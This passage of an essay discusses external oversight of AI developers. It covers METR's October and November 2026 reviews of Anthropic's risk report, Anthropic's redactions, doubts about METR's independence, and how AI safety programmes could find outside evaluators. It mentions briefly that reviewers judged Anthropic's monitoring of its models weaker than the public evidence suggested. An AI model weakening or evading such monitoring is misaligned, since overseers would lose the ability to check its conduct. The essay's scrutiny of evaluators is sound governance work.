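Jurkovic and colleagues had fairly little access, and Anthropic could veto their review. Within weeks, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and a place to work. The next reviews came out on November 5.

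| | October review | November reviews |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact information that wasn't public |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its assessment of AI-assisted research |
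| METR's conclusion | Risk probably low, but the methods were inadequate | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

The warning threshold comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The heavy redactions were in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers when redactions affected them.

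With more access, METR therefore learned more but could show readers less of its evidence. Its conclusions in the October review depended on a report that had a public version. In November, readers had to trust METR's judgement of redacted evidence, much of which METR found open to several plausible interpretations.

Withholding evidence for a good reason can still make a company look better. In October, the reviewers of Anthropic's report saw examples that were missing from the public version, and because of them thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for leaving the examples out.

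### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges pointed out that accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Anthropic can also take away any power METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

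METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply say what Anthropic wants, since an evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would be unlikely to call the company's report far from adequate. But in its reviews of October 2025 and of October and November 2026, METR criticized some of the reasoning or evidence and still agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk was low, but so might one that felt free to criticize the methods and had something to lose by rejecting the conclusion. Readers will learn more about METR's independence when it reviews a model whose risk it thinks is high.

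*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposed, as a partial remedy, that evaluators publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outside scientists could then judge how well the evaluators had done their work, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. These scientists would have different incentives from company employees, because a catastrophe would harm them but they would gain much less from faster progress. Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

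Cotra also thought that companies' claims about safety were mostly too vague to verify, so investigators should produce new evidence instead of checking those claims. The same problem applies to programmes and funds. EA Funds called the Long-Term Future Fund "highly impactful", which nobody can verify, but an investigator could find out what happened to 50 randomly chosen grantees.

The November redactions show how hard this advice is to follow when a company controls the evidence. A second evaluator with no ties to METR or Anthropic could examine the same private files and reach its own verdict before seeing METR's. Readers still wouldn't see the files, but two matching verdicts would be more credible than one.

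### Where could programmes find an outsider?

Evaluators of AI safety programmes face a milder version of METR's problem. A fellowship owns the applications, waiting lists and mentor ratings that would reveal its counterfactual impact, and it can refuse to share them with an evaluator it expects to be harsh. Most of these data wouldn't help a competitor build a dangerous model, so the main obstacle is privacy, which an evaluator can protect by publishing totals without names. A large funder could make access a condition of its grants and choose the evaluator itself. The programme then couldn't shut out a critic, but the critic would depend on the funder's goodwill.

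Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It is working with METR and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture is outside the social world that worries Gyges, but it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

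People who meet Anthropic's conditions would be even harder to find for AI safety programmes. Townsend had some experience of making grants in the area but said that his team lacked deep expertise and that experts often disagreed even about whether a grant was good or bad. People with more expertise tend to have been fellows, mentors or grantees.

An evaluation specialist from global health or education could find the comparison group, follow up the applicants and count the results, none of which requires an opinion about AI. AI safety researchers with different views could then supply separate weights for the value of the research. The specialist would have no reason to protect the field, and readers could see how much of the final estimate came from the researchers' opinions.

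Ozzie Gooen, who suggested Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund, read the private version and found few surprises. He guessed that regular readers of the forums could have predicted most of the verdicts. But Gooen and Sempere came from the same community and had probably heard many of the same things about the grantees. A donor outside that community couldn't have predicted the verdicts and wouldn't know whether to trust an insider's predictions.

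Money shouldn't be the main obstacle to independent assessment. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, and half a percent of that would pay for 78 assessments at Arb's price. A single small donor has little reason to pay for even one, because the benefit goes to everyone who reads it. Large funders would gain more because they fund many programmes, but they would be paying for assessments that could show their own grants had failed.
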